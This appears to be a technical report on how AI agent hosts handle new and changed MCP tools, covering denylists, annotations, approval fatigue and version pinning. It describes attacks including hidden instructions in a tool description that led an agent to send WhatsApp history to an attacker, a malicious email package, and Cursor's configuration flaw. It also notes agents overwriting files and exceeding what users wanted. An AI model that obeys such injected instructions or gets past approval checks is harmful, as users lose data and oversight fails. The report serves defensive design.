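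No matter who classifies the tools, a new one will be unlabelled for a time. If the host treats unlabelled tools as harmless, `replace_file` still gets through. If it treats them as capable of anything, the effect rules block them until someone classifies them as safe, so for new tools the denylist works like an allowlist.

### The hints that servers supply

The standard place for such labels in MCP is the annotations in a tool's definition. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four that describe behaviour. `readOnlyHint` indicates whether a tool leaves its environment unchanged. For a tool that makes changes, `destructiveHint` indicates whether those changes are destructive or only add something. `idempotentHint` indicates whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and `openWorldHint` indicates whether the tool deals with outside systems.

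By default, a host should assume that a tool without annotations can make changes, that these may be destructive, that repeating a call is unsafe and that the tool reaches outside systems. An honest operator would mark `read_file` as read-only and leave `replace_file` at the default, destructive, so a host that blocked destructive tools would prevent the loss of the contract.

The same rule would not reproduce the team's denylist, though. An email adds a message to someone's inbox and erases nothing, so an operator could honestly mark `send_mail` as non-destructive. The same is arguably true of a payment tool, which just adds a transaction. The rule could also use `openWorldHint`, but it would then block `create_issue`, which the team wants to keep. None of the four hints corresponds to sending or paying. By March 2026, MCP contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or related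 features, including one on trust and sensitivity.

A larger obstacle is that the server supplies the hints. A malicious operator can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files, and the host can detect this only after the call. The specification therefore tells clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. The documentation of the official TypeScript software development kit, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

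MCP's designers disagreed from the beginning about how clients should treat annotations. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title. Under the compromise they reached, every annotation is only a hint, and each client decides how much weight to give it.

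The compromise makes some sense because the two errors have different consequences. If an untrusted server marks a harmless tool as destructive, the user loses a little convenience, but if it marks a destructive tool as harmless, a host that relies on the label skips the check. A cautious host could therefore use hints to add restrictions but never to remove them. A denylist that blocks only tools marked as destructive would still fail, because a dishonest operator would leave the mark off.

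A company has more reason to trust annotations if it runs its own servers and can hold the people who write the annotations to account. But according to Model Context Protocol, most clients don't distinguish such servers from others, and trust any server that someone has installed.

Even trustworthy servers often provide no hints. In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of tools had no annotations. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated all their tools and 122 annotated none. On an unannotated server, a host that follows the cautious defaults treats a tool that reads the weather the same as one that wipes a disk.

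Where annotations exist, they may not reflect much thought. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) recorded the hints on 98,291 tools that remote servers offered in July 2026. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% used more than one combination of hints, so most operators distinguished between some of their tools. But the distinctions were coarse, since a single combination covered 79.4% of the tools on the median server that supplied hints. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the presence of a hint is weak evidence that anyone chose it.

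Few hosts act on a destructive hint. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts and kits, and in 39 of them the hint did not change how an ordinary call was handled by default. The clearest exception was Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which asks the user about a call unless the server has marked the tool as read-only and not destructive, or as non-destructive and confined to a closed system. Codex CLI therefore asks about a new tool that has no annotations, but may run one with false annotations without asking.

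The Model Context Protocol advises host developers to use hints from untrusted servers mainly to inform the user, and to rely on fixed controls for safety. To guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, the protocol recommends a sandbox or network restrictions, which can limit even a tool that nobody has classified yet.

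## Asking about or refusing tools that no rule mentions

If a host by default asks about or refuses every tool that the team has not yet reviewed, it can handle a new tool cautiously without knowing what the tool does.

### The overwritten contract under each default

The small team's host runs any tool call that no rule matches, so when the agent used `replace_file` to save a new contract over last year's, the call went through and the old text was lost.

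If the host had asked first, a team member would have seen two warnings, an unfamiliar tool name and the path of an old file. But they were expecting the agent to save a contract, and the request looked like it would do that, so they might have approved it without reading the path.

If the host had refused the call, the old contract would have survived even if nobody was paying attention. The agent would have received an error and probably put the draft in its answer for someone to save by hand. The host would also have refused a call with the correct path, so the team would have had to save every draft by hand until somebody allowed the tool.

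Asking only works if somebody is there to answer. When nobody is, as in an overnight run, hosts handle the question differently. In tests by Yao and colleagues, Codex CLI refused deletions when it ran without an interactive user, because nobody could approve them. Crush, another coding agent, approves calls automatically in such runs. Anthropic's hosted agents wait indefinitely for an answer. A team that chooses "ask" for a scheduled job should therefore find out what its host does before the first run.

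Many hosts also save the user's answer to an approval prompt. In Zed, a user can approve an MCP tool permanently, and the approval covers every call to that tool, whatever the arguments. If a team member approves `replace_file` this way during a call with the correct path, Zed won't prompt them before a later call that would replace the wrong file.

### What current products do with a new tool

Several products require the user's approval by default. GitHub's Copilot CLI requests permission before any action that could modify the user's system, unless the user has already allowed it. The user can approve a tool once, for the session, or permanently for the current repository. The `--allow-all` option (or `--yolo`) changes the default to running everything. GitHub strongly recommends using it only in an isolated environment and warns users never to set up a shortcut that applies it every time.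 A tool left off the `--available-tools` list stays unavailable even if a separate rule allows it.

Managed Agents is a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers. Under Anthropic's *Permission policies*, its built-in tools run automatically by default, while tools from MCP servers need approval. Anthropic's stated reason is that a tool newly added to an MCP server should not run in a customer's application without approval. The distinction makes sense because Anthropic chooses the built-in tools but doesn't control what an MCP server will offer later. A customer can let a trusted server's tools run automatically, but then any tool the server's operator adds later will also run without approval.

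Zed also asks by default. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, a user can set the default to confirm, allow or deny, for all tools or for a single tool. However, the first sample configuration on that page sets the general default to "allow" and requires confirmation only for the terminal. If someone copies it, their editor will run new MCP tools without asking.

Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft sells for keeping cloud systems running, is more permissive. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, it checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules. If no rule matches a call, and neither the tool nor its connector requires approval, the call runs in every mode. Administrators who write only deny rules therefore have a denylist with the "run" default, as the small team does. Ask rules don't guarantee that a person reviews a call, because the agent approves those calls itself in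 Autonomous mode.

Some enterprise products are built to pick up new tools quickly. In Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, Microsoft automatically makes available every tool that a connected MCP server publishes, and later changes on the server also appear in Copilot Studio. Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* explains that all of a server's tools are on by default, and that the agent's builder has to turn off an "Allow all" switch before choosing among them.

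Microsoft 365 Copilot is moving the same way. Its agents have used a list of tools fixed when the developer published the agent, in effect an allowlist, so a new tool stayed out until the developer published again. Microsoft is replacing this with "dynamic tool discovery", in which a running agent gets its tools directly from the server, starting with Microsoft's own agents. Administrators have no separate switch for the feature, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*. They can disable an agent or limit who may use it. Microsoft screens new and changed tools before activating them and blocks any that fail. This may well stop malicious tools, but `replace_file` is an ordinary tool, and Microsoft can't know that a particular customer never wants an agent to overwrite a contract.

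OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a setting for new actions in the apps that company versions of ChatGPT can use. For many apps, an administrator can enable all new actions, only those that read data, or none. The read-only option would allow a new `search_files` action and block a new `replace_file`, provided that someone has correctly classified the first as reading and the second as writing. OpenAI's defaults vary by type of customer. When it moved actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into its Google Drive app, it left them off for Enterprise and Edu customers until an administrator enabled them, but turned them on for Business customers.

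### How often nobody is asked

Yao and colleagues measured how often these defaults leave a destructive call without human approval. They sampled 1,000 repositories from the official MCP registry, taking the 200 with the most GitHub stars and drawing 800 at random from the other eligible ones. Their program flagged tools that might be destructive. Language models then read the code of 366 of these tools and judged 269 destructive.

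For the host side, they used the 41 open-source hosts mentioned earlier, 25 applications and 16 SDKs. An AI coding agent traced how each host's source code handles an ordinary MCP call under default settings. A second agent, from a different company, independently traced 20 of the hosts and got the same result for each. The 32 hosts with no approval step included 16 of the applications and all the SDKs. Of the other nine, seven asked the user for approval, Codex CLI relied on annotations, and one left the decision to a language model.

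They then paired each destructive tool with each host. An MCP server can also ask the user a question through the host, which is called elicitation, so a pairing counted as protected if either the server or the host obtained a human decision. Nothing enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairings with applications, or in 74.9% of pairings when the SDKs were included.

The host's default determined most of these outcomes. Among pairings with hosts that had no approval step, the server asked the user in only 3.3%. Some server developers expect the host to ask. Yao and colleagues cite a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default for this reason. A database server in the registry asks before it deletes a database, but proceeds with the deletion if the host can't relay the question. Cline and LibreChat, two of the applications in the study, neither relay such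 questions nor ask the user themselves, so a user who connects either of them to that server gets no warning before a deletion.

The 60.7% is not the share of real destructive calls that go unapproved, because every pairing with a given tool counts equally, however many people use the host, and users can change the defaults. The figure also depends heavily on which products are included. It fell to 47.5% when Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor. That is about the share expected if none of the pairings with those seven ran unapproved, although the researchers had to rely on documentation to assess those applications.

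### The price of asking about more tools

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the defaults changed. The table gives their results for the 25 applications. Its last column covers tools that their program flagged as possibly destructive but the language models classified as harmless.

| Change | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless flagged tools that need approval |
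|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless annotations mark the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Servers refuse unless a person has answered | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions to the user helps little because few servers ask questions. If servers refused calls whenever they couldn't reach a person, no destructive tool would run without approval, but most destructive tools would not run at all. A server also can't detect that the host has already asked the user, so it would refuse some calls the user had just approved.

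Under the third change, the host asks about every tool unless the server has marked it as read-only or non-destructive. This would add human approval to about 55 of every 100 pairings of a destructive tool with a host. The 5.4% that would still run without approval involve destructive tools whose annotations wrongly mark them as safe. This figure leaves out the many destructive tools that the program failed to flag, some of which also have such annotations. With those included, at least 10.6% of pairings across all 41 hosts would still run without approval, compared with 77.3% under the present defaults.

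People would also have to approve many more harmless calls. For every 100 pairings of a harmless flagged tool with an application, about 50 more would need approval, because most servers that offer such tools don't mark them as safe. Harmless tools are also much more common than destructive ones. The 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full contained 1,200 harmless tools and 319 destructive ones. If 82.6% of the harmless tools needed approval, that would be about 990, compared with at most 285 of the destructive ones, or more than three harmless tools for each destructive one. The true ratio may be lower, since operators are probably more careful to mark an obvious lookup tool as read-only.

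However, this calculation assumes that the user has no allow rules. If the small team allowed the five tools it has already reviewed, the host would ask only about other tools. The team would see a request when the agent called the new `replace_file` tool, but none for the hundreds of earlier calls to `read_file`. Allowing routine calls therefore greatly reduces how often the host has to ask.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

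People who receive too many requests may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%.

A prompt seldom changes what happens. At a 93% approval rate, users approve about 13 requests for each one they refuse, and at 97% about 32. If each request takes a few seconds and breaks the user's concentration, users lose considerable time and focus to requests they would approve anyway.

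But a high approval rate doesn't show that users have stopped reading. If one request in 100 is harmful, a careful user who refuses only that one approves 99%, while a user who clicks "yes" without looking approves 100%. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests deserved a refusal and whether the user refused those. Users may also have turned down the 7% because those requests were unhelpful rather than dangerous. And most of these requests came from a coding agent doing routine work, so people might look harder at a tool they have never seen before.

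Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from fatigue. But even early on, roughly five out of six testers missed the danger, so reducing the number of prompts would solve only part of the problem.

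Anthropic ran the study while promoting an alternative to prompts, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. People guarding their own work may do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do far better for human approval to be a reliable barrier.

The alternative is auto mode, in which a separate language model, the classifier, reviews calls that no earlier rule has settled. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another. This gives new MCP tools a fourth possible default, between asking the user and running without asking. The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, so it might detect a call that replaces an old contract when the user asked for a new one.

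It also makes mistakes. Anthropic found that an earlier version let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company says switching to it is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had used Claude Code's bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, usually one broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. For these people, the "ask" default rarely produces a prompt, and their deny rules may be the only rules that still stop a call.

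### The case for denylists

A denylist is worth keeping partly because it limits the effect of an overly broad allow rule. Allow rules can only add to what an agent may do, so if one careless wildcard matches a huge number of calls, adding a narrower allow rule won't reduce that number. If A is the set of calls that the allow rules match and D the set that the deny rules match, a host that refuses everything else permits A \ D, so the calls in D stay blocked however large A becomes.

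A denylist is therefore useful wherever several people can change the rules. In Azure SRE Agent, any user can allow a tool for one conversation, for instance to handle an emergency at night, but only an administrator can write deny rules, and the user's allow rule can't override them. Whether anything else can override a deny rule depends on the product. Microsoft lets a script installed by an administrator approve a call despite a deny rule, and records each time this happens.

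Denylists also need little upkeep, according to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A company with hundreds of AWS accounts can set limits for all of them with service control policies (SCPs). AWS's *Strategies for using SCPs* describes both denylists and allowlists. The standard setup is a denylist. A policy named `FullAWSAccess` allows every service, and administrators add statements that deny particular services or actions. Nobody has to update these statements when AWS launches a new service. They also tend to be shorter than allow statements, which helps because AWS limits the size of a policy, and administrators can restrict them to certain resources or conditions.

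A company with an allowlist has to change its policy before anyone can use a new service. Similarly, an agent with an allowlist can fail at a task because an operator has replaced an old tool with a better one under a new name. In a nightly job, the team may lose several days of work before anyone notices. With a denylist, the agent starts using the new tool and the job continues. A denylist may be the better choice where the data is easy to restore and the servers belong to the same company.

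But the AWS comparison leaves out a second check. A service control policy doesn't grant permissions, as AWS explains. It sets the maximum that an account may have, and a person or program in that account can use a service only if another policy grants access. So if the denylist misses a new service, AWS still refuses access by default. The small team's agent has no such check, so when the denylist misses `replace_file`, the call goes straight to the server.

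An agent keeps working when nobody updates its denylist, but it can also use any harmful new tool that the list doesn't cover. When a denylist seems to need little upkeep, that is partly because nobody has reviewed the new tools.

### Restrictive defaults with deny rules on top

AWS describes the ideal as a combination of an allowlist that names the approved services for the whole company and deny statements that block specific actions, rather than a denylist alone. The example policy in AWS's *SCP evaluation* allows three services, including the one that manages the company's group of accounts, but denies that service's action for leaving the group. If AWS launches a new service, it stays blocked until someone adds it to the allowlist. The policy still leaves a small gap, because the wildcard for each allowed service also covers any action AWS later adds to that service.

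AWS also warns against using allow statements alone, because a broad one can override a narrower one that somebody else wrote.

Agents can use the same design, and several hosts already support it:

- In Copilot CLI, one of GitHub's examples combines the git rules described earlier with a list of only five available tools. The five include the shell, so the user still has to judge requests to run other commands.
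- In Anthropic's kit for developers, a program can list the tools it allows and select a mode called `dontAsk`, which turns every prompt into a refusal. Anthropic suggests this for locked-down agents. Calls that never need approval, such as reading files in the working folder, run even if they are not on the list.
- In Managed Agents, a customer can keep the "ask" default for a server and approve individual tools by name, so that only new or unreviewed tools cause an interruption.
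- In Azure SRE Agent, allow rules take priority over ask rules. An administrator could therefore write an ask rule that matches every tool, allow the reviewed ones, and deny the most dangerous. This works only outside Autonomous mode.

The small team could allow its five safe tools by exact name, keep the two deny rules, and have the host ask about everything else while someone is at work and refuse it at night. The agent would read files and report bugs as freely as before. The first call to `replace_file` would trigger a prompt, and because the team would see few prompts, someone would be more likely to read it. The person who answers should approve only that call and make no permanent decision until someone has checked what the tool can do.

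Under this configuration, the host would refuse `delete_file` and `send_mail` at night even without the rules on them. The rules matter if someone later gets tired of adding tools one by one and allows everything on the files server. The host would still block `delete_file`, but it would run `replace_file` unless whoever reviewed that tool had also written a deny rule for it.

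## Server updates that change a tool but keep its name

Allowing tools by exact name keeps a new tool such as `replace_file` from running unnoticed. But when a server's operator changes a tool and keeps its name, the rules still allow it, even though the small team reviewed only the earlier version.

### An inbox tool with a new option

Suppose the operator of the mail server updates `read_inbox`. The old definition had one parameter, the number of messages to return. The new one adds an optional parameter, `delete_after_reading`, which makes the server delete the messages after returning them. The operator may have added it for customers who use an agent to empty a mailbox that fills up with automatic alerts. Calls without the option work as before, so nobody on the team has a reason to read the definition again.

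The client fetches the new definition and the host passes it to the model. A week later, a team member asks the agent to summarise the morning's emails and clear the inbox, meaning that it should archive them. The model calls `read_inbox` with the new option set to true. The host compares the tool's name with its two deny rules, finds no match and forwards the call. The team member gets a good summary, but the emails are gone, including an order that nobody had copied elsewhere.

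An allowlist that named `read_inbox` would have let the same call through, as with the altered `read_file` earlier. So would a permanent approval in an editor such as Zed.

If the host can match arguments, the team could write a narrower allow rule that permits `read_inbox` only when the call contains no parameter except the number of messages. The default rule would then apply to any call with the new option. Writing such a rule for every tool is tedious, and the rule works only if the change is visible in the call. If the operator had made the server delete every message it returned, without changing the tool's definition, the harmful call would look the same as the old harmless one.

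Deny rules are more reliable than allow rules when a tool changes but keeps its name. The team's rule on `send_mail` blocks every call to that tool, however the operator changes its code. It fails only if the ability to send mail moves to a tool with another name.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is any change in a tool's definition, behaviour or network address after someone has reviewed the tool. Security researchers call it a rug pull when an operator deliberately makes such a change to turn an approved tool against its users. The three kinds of drift differ in who can notice them.

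| What changes | What the host receives | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The definition, such as the description or the parameters | A new definition under the old name | The host, if it kept the old definition |
| The code behind an unchanged definition | The same definition as before | For a local package, anyone who compares the two versions. For a remote server, only the operator, until the effects show |
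| The server's address or owner | Possibly the same definition, from someone else's server | Anyone who compares registry entries can see a new address. A new owner may leave no trace |

The host is best placed to notice a changed definition because it receives every definition before the model does. The model reads the new text but has no record of the old one, and the user sees only what the host displays. The official MCP registry doesn't show the change either, because its format has no place for tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the registry and found no tool definitions in any of them. The registry stores a short description of each server, along with its packages and addresses, so an operator can redefine every tool on a server without changing the server's entry.

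Changes to a server's code are harder to detect when the server is remote. A local server is a package on the user's own machine, and its code stays the same until someone or an automatic update installs another version. Researchers can download both versions and compare them line by line. The operator of a remote server can replace its code for every user at once, leaving no old copy to compare. Even if the operator publishes the source code, users can't easily check that the server runs it. Remote servers are becoming more common. Between July 14 and August 22, 2026, the share of registry servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7%, while the share available only as local packages fell from 50.4% to 43.6%, according to Afsar.

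A local server is an ordinary program, usually with the same access to the machine as the person who started it. It can read files or contact other computers as soon as it starts, before the agent has called any tool. Denylists and allowlists of tools apply only to the tool calls that the host forwards, so they don't restrict this, although a sandbox can.

A change of owner is the hardest change to see. The registry links each name to a GitHub account or a verified web domain, so a stranger can't simply claim an abandoned name. But if the owner sells the account or someone steals it, the name stays the same. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) found 778 cases over 89 days in which a name vanished from the registry and later returned, a possible sign of a new owner. In 735 of them the entry came back unchanged, which suggests temporary faults rather than new owners,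 but the data don't include ownership.

Users can also register a new server under an old name. If the server registered as "files" in Claude Code stops working and an administrator registers another company's server under the same name, the old rules apply to tools that nobody has reviewed. Remote servers fail often enough to make this plausible. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,869 of them every week in *MCPEvol-Bench*, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

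### The fact tool that changed after approval

The security company Invariant Labs described the MCP rug pull on April 1, 2025, in *MCP Security Notification*. It compared the rug pull to a known problem with package indexes, the public collections from which programmers install software. Someone can upload a package to an index and later add harmful code to it.

Six days later, the company demonstrated a rug pull in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). Its researchers connected an agent in the code editor Cursor to two servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp and one they controlled. The user approved a tool on the second server that returned a random fact of the day. When that server started a second time, it kept the tool's name but supplied a new description containing hidden instructions about how to send WhatsApp messages. The user got no new approval request. The agent then sent the user's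 chat history to a phone number the researchers had chosen.

The agent never needed to call the fact tool, so a deny rule that only blocked calls to it would have made no difference. The model receives each tool's description in the tool list, and a malicious description can affect how it uses other tools. To keep the description away from the model, the host has to leave the tool out of the list, as Copilot CLI does with excluded tools. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the malicious server wouldn't have helped either, because the agent sent the data through the trusted server.

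A denylist that blocked the WhatsApp server's sending tool would have stopped this attack, whatever the new description contained. Asking the user was less reliable. Cursor asked for confirmation before sending the message, but its dialog showed what looked like a short greeting, and the user had to scroll sideways to see the chat history.

Invariant Labs gives no success rate for its demonstration, which shows that the attack can work but not how often. The company was also promoting its own security software. But the weakness in the approval process doesn't depend on the model. A host that requests approval for a tool only once and never compares definitions will miss the change, even if a better model ignores the malicious text. The programmer Simon Willison drew a similar distinction in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025). He knew of no convincing general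 defence against prompt injection, but thought clients could prevent rug pulls of this kind by showing users the original tool descriptions and alerting them to any change.

A year later, there was still little sign of real attacks of this type. PolicyLayer, which sells MCP security products, found no publicly named victim of a changed tool definition as of April 2026. This is fairly weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because victims might not know about the change or might not want to report it.

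### The email package that copied every message

The postmark-mcp package reached users. It was a local server that let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Anyone could install it from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's official project and published it under the same name.

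Koi reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's address. Nothing else changed, so a host that compared the old and new tool definitions would have found them identical.

A person approving each email would probably have missed the attack too. The host shows the call the model requested, with the intended recipient and text, but the server added the extra recipient after the host forwarded the call. Restricting the server's network access might not have worked either, because the server needed to reach Postmark to do its job and the extra copy was part of the email it sent there. Koi's software detected the attack by flagging a change in the package's behaviour between versions, which was possible because the code was public.

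If an agent's job is to send email, a denylist can't block the sending tool without making the agent useless. But the small team doesn't need its agent to send email, so its rule blocking `send_mail` would have kept the altered code from running.

The damage is hard to estimate. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, assuming 1,500 downloads a week with a fifth of them in active use. Koi calls this a guess, names no victims and sells a product meant to stop such packages. The Hacker News (2025) counted 1,643 downloads in total. Downloads can include repeated installations and automated copies, so the number of people affected may be much lower.

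The dates also make this a less typical rug pull than Koi's account suggests, in which developers had come to trust the package before it turned malicious. Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months first, but the developer uploaded this one on September 15, 2025, according to The Hacker News, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to September 17. Koi published its report on September 25, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. If these dates are right, the clean versions were current for about two days and the malicious one for up to a week. Many users probably installed the malicious version first, and a careful check before installation might have found the extra line. Only people who updated from a clean version had a tool change after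 they approved it.

After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm. Copies already on users' machines kept working and sending emails to his address. A remote server would have stopped working for everyone when its operator switched it off.

### The configuration that Cursor did not check again

In the Cursor flaw (CVE-2025-54136), the user approved an MCP entry in a configuration file. Programmers working on a project together often share such files along with the code. For a local server, the entry contains the command that the editor runs to start it. Like a remote server's address, this command determines which program the server's name refers to.

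Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu of Check Point (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor did not ask for approval again when an approved entry changed. Someone with access to the shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command with a malicious one. Cursor would run the new command every time the colleague opened the project.

The command runs when the server starts, before the agent calls any tools, so the host never checks it against the deny or allow rules. Blocking every tool on the server would not have stopped it.

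The researchers notified Cursor on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released a fix on July 29. According to Cyber Security News, the editor now asks for approval after any change to an MCP configuration, even an extra space. The flaw became public on August 5, and Tenable, another security company, says that attackers had not exploited it before then. The flaw therefore counts as a demonstration, although it affected a widely used product.

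The fix is a simple form of pinning, which means recording exactly what someone approved and refusing or flagging anything else. But it covers only the configuration. If a remote server's operator changes a tool, the address in the file stays the same, so it doesn't prompt the user.

### How often servers change

Three studies from 2026 measured ordinary change on a large scale. Their results look contradictory at first because they counted different things.

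Kraishan examined all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had more than one published version, and Kraishan compared each of their versions with the next. Bharti recorded the registry 120 times between April 30 and July 28 and counted how many entries changed within a given number of days. Liu and colleagues installed 515 servers from npm, with 9,273 versions in total, and compared the tools in each server's first version with those in its latest.

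| Study | What could change | Period | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | A server's description, packages or addresses | All versions since September 2025 | 51.1% of servers with several versions |
| Kraishan | The address of a remote server | Same | 4.2% of servers with several versions |
| Bharti | Any field in a server's registry entry | 89 days | 19.1% of servers |
| Bharti | The server's description | 89 days | 6.9% of servers |
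| Liu and colleagues | A tool's definition or implementation | First version to latest | 32.5% of tools modified, 22.1% deprecated |

Afsar cites Bharti's panel as showing that 8.6% of servers rewrote their descriptions at least once. The 6.9% figure comes from Bharti's revised paper and covers only servers observed for nearly the full 89 days.

The two registry studies' results differ partly because they use different denominators. Kraishan counted only servers with more than one version, since the others have no earlier version to compare. As a share of all 21,643 servers, Kraishan's 51.1% becomes 21%. For descriptions alone, 36.4% of servers with several versions had a change, or 15% of all servers. The 15% is still about twice Bharti's figure, but Kraishan's data cover up to eleven months and Bharti's cover three. Kraishan also includes corrections that developers made within hours of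 publishing a server, some of them before Bharti first recorded it.

Neither registry study measured changes in tools. The "description" in both is the short text about the whole server, which the registry limits to 100 characters. A developer can change this text and the server's tools independently. Bharti warns against treating the 75% of servers whose entries never changed as safe, because their tools may have changed many times.

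Liu and colleagues examined the tools themselves, so their figures are the most relevant to someone writing permission rules. If the small team's seven tools followed the same pattern, two or three would have changed by the latest version, and one or two would be gone. These numbers are probably too high for a typical server, because the 515 servers averaged 18 versions each, compared with about three in the registry as a whole. Liu and colleagues also took most of the servers from popular lists and platforms and kept only those they could run, so the sample favours servers with active developers.

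The study gives no percentage for added tools, but later server versions had more tools on average than earlier ones, and adding a tool was among the six most common types of change. Bharti offers a rough measure based on the 861 servers in the registry that stated how many tools they had. Over the 89 days, those numbers rose 248 times and fell 17 times, for a net gain of 2,435 tools. One server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. The operators reported these numbers themselves, and Bharti did not check them against the servers.

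An agent can keep an ability even after the tool that provided it is removed. Liu and colleagues describe one type of update in which the developer removes an old tool and moves its main function into another. If the operator of the files server removed `delete_file` and gave `list_files` an option to delete the files it lists, the team's deny rule would match nothing, but the agent could still delete files.

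### Which servers change most

In Bharti's data, the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes to registry entries, so a team that extrapolates from the daily rate of change will overestimate how many servers change in a month. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If a new random set of servers had changed each day, about 36% would have changed within 30 days. Only 11.9% did, because the same servers kept changing.

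New servers also change more often than old ones. Bharti followed 5,594 servers from their first week in the registry to their tenth, and the rate fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 server-days. In Kraishan's data, at least half of the servers that ever changed first did so less than a day after publication. If a team approves a server on its first day, the review may be out of date that same day, whereas a server that has been stable for months is less likely to change soon.

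Kraishan also scanned the servers' source code for security weaknesses. Servers whose description or destination had changed while their identifiers stayed the same had about three times the odds of a serious finding (odds ratio 2.96). The scanner was unreliable, since only 56% of a sample of its findings were real, and Kraishan doesn't claim that the changes caused the weaknesses. The most likely explanation is that careless developers produce both. Even so, a team that can't read the code can easily watch for frequent unexplained changes as a warning sign.

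### Why most drift is maintenance

The most common changes in Liu and colleagues' study are routine. Developers reword descriptions, add or replace tools, and give existing tools new optional parameters. In one example, a tool that searches for train tickets gains parameters for minimum and maximum price. Such changes usually make the server more useful, and the new option on `read_inbox` could easily be one of them.

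There is little evidence of widespread malice. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for obvious hidden instructions in tool descriptions, like those in Invariant Labs' demonstration, and found none. The search relied on text patterns, so it would have missed disguised instructions, and a remote server may run different code from what its operator publishes. Many of the 370 servers that moved to another address probably just changed hosting companies, and Kraishan does not claim that any were malicious. But the registry can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify existing clients of either.

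Even well-intentioned updates can cause agents to make mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested twelve models on 201 tasks, using the original servers and then the same servers after five rounds of changes that a language model wrote to imitate real updates. Another model graded the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.23 to 6.24, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. In one case, an agent missed most of the trains between two cities because a reworded parameter description led it to search between two particular stations. No permission rule would have caught this error, because the call was allowed and harmless.

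The effect of real updates is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that three models scored lower on older versions of real servers than on the current ones. The researchers treat this as support for their main result, but it might equally mean that developers tend to improve their tools over time.

Legitimate changes are so common that a change alone is weak evidence that a tool is dangerous. A host could ask for fresh approval whenever a tool's definition changed, but its users would mostly be approving reworded descriptions and new search filters. The one malicious update known to have reached users, in postmark-mcp, would not have triggered a request because it left the tool's definition unchanged.

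## Detecting changed tools by pinning, signing and testing

A host has to detect that a tool has changed before it can ask for fresh approval. No single method covers every kind of change. The host can compare the tool's definition with the approved one, pin the version of the server's package, verify a digital signature, or call the tool with known inputs and compare the answers.

### Pinning a tool definition

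A host can pin a definition in five steps:

1. When it first receives the tool, it rewrites the definition in a standard form.
2. It computes a hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and practically any edit to the text produces a different one.
3. When the user approves the tool, the host stores the hash and the full definition under the names of the server and the tool.
4. Each time the client fetches the tool list, the host repeats the first two steps and compares the new hash with the stored one.
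5. If the hashes differ, the host withholds the tool from the model, refuses calls to it and shows the user what changed.

The standard form is necessary because tool definitions are written in JSON, which allows the same data to be written in several ways. A server might list the fields in a different order after a restart, which would change the hash even though the tool was the same. assay-core, an open-source library for evaluating agents, therefore converts definitions to canonical JSON, which has a fixed field order and no optional spaces, before hashing them with SHA-256. Bharti got 34 false alarms because one program had stripped spaces from registry descriptions before hashing them and another had not.

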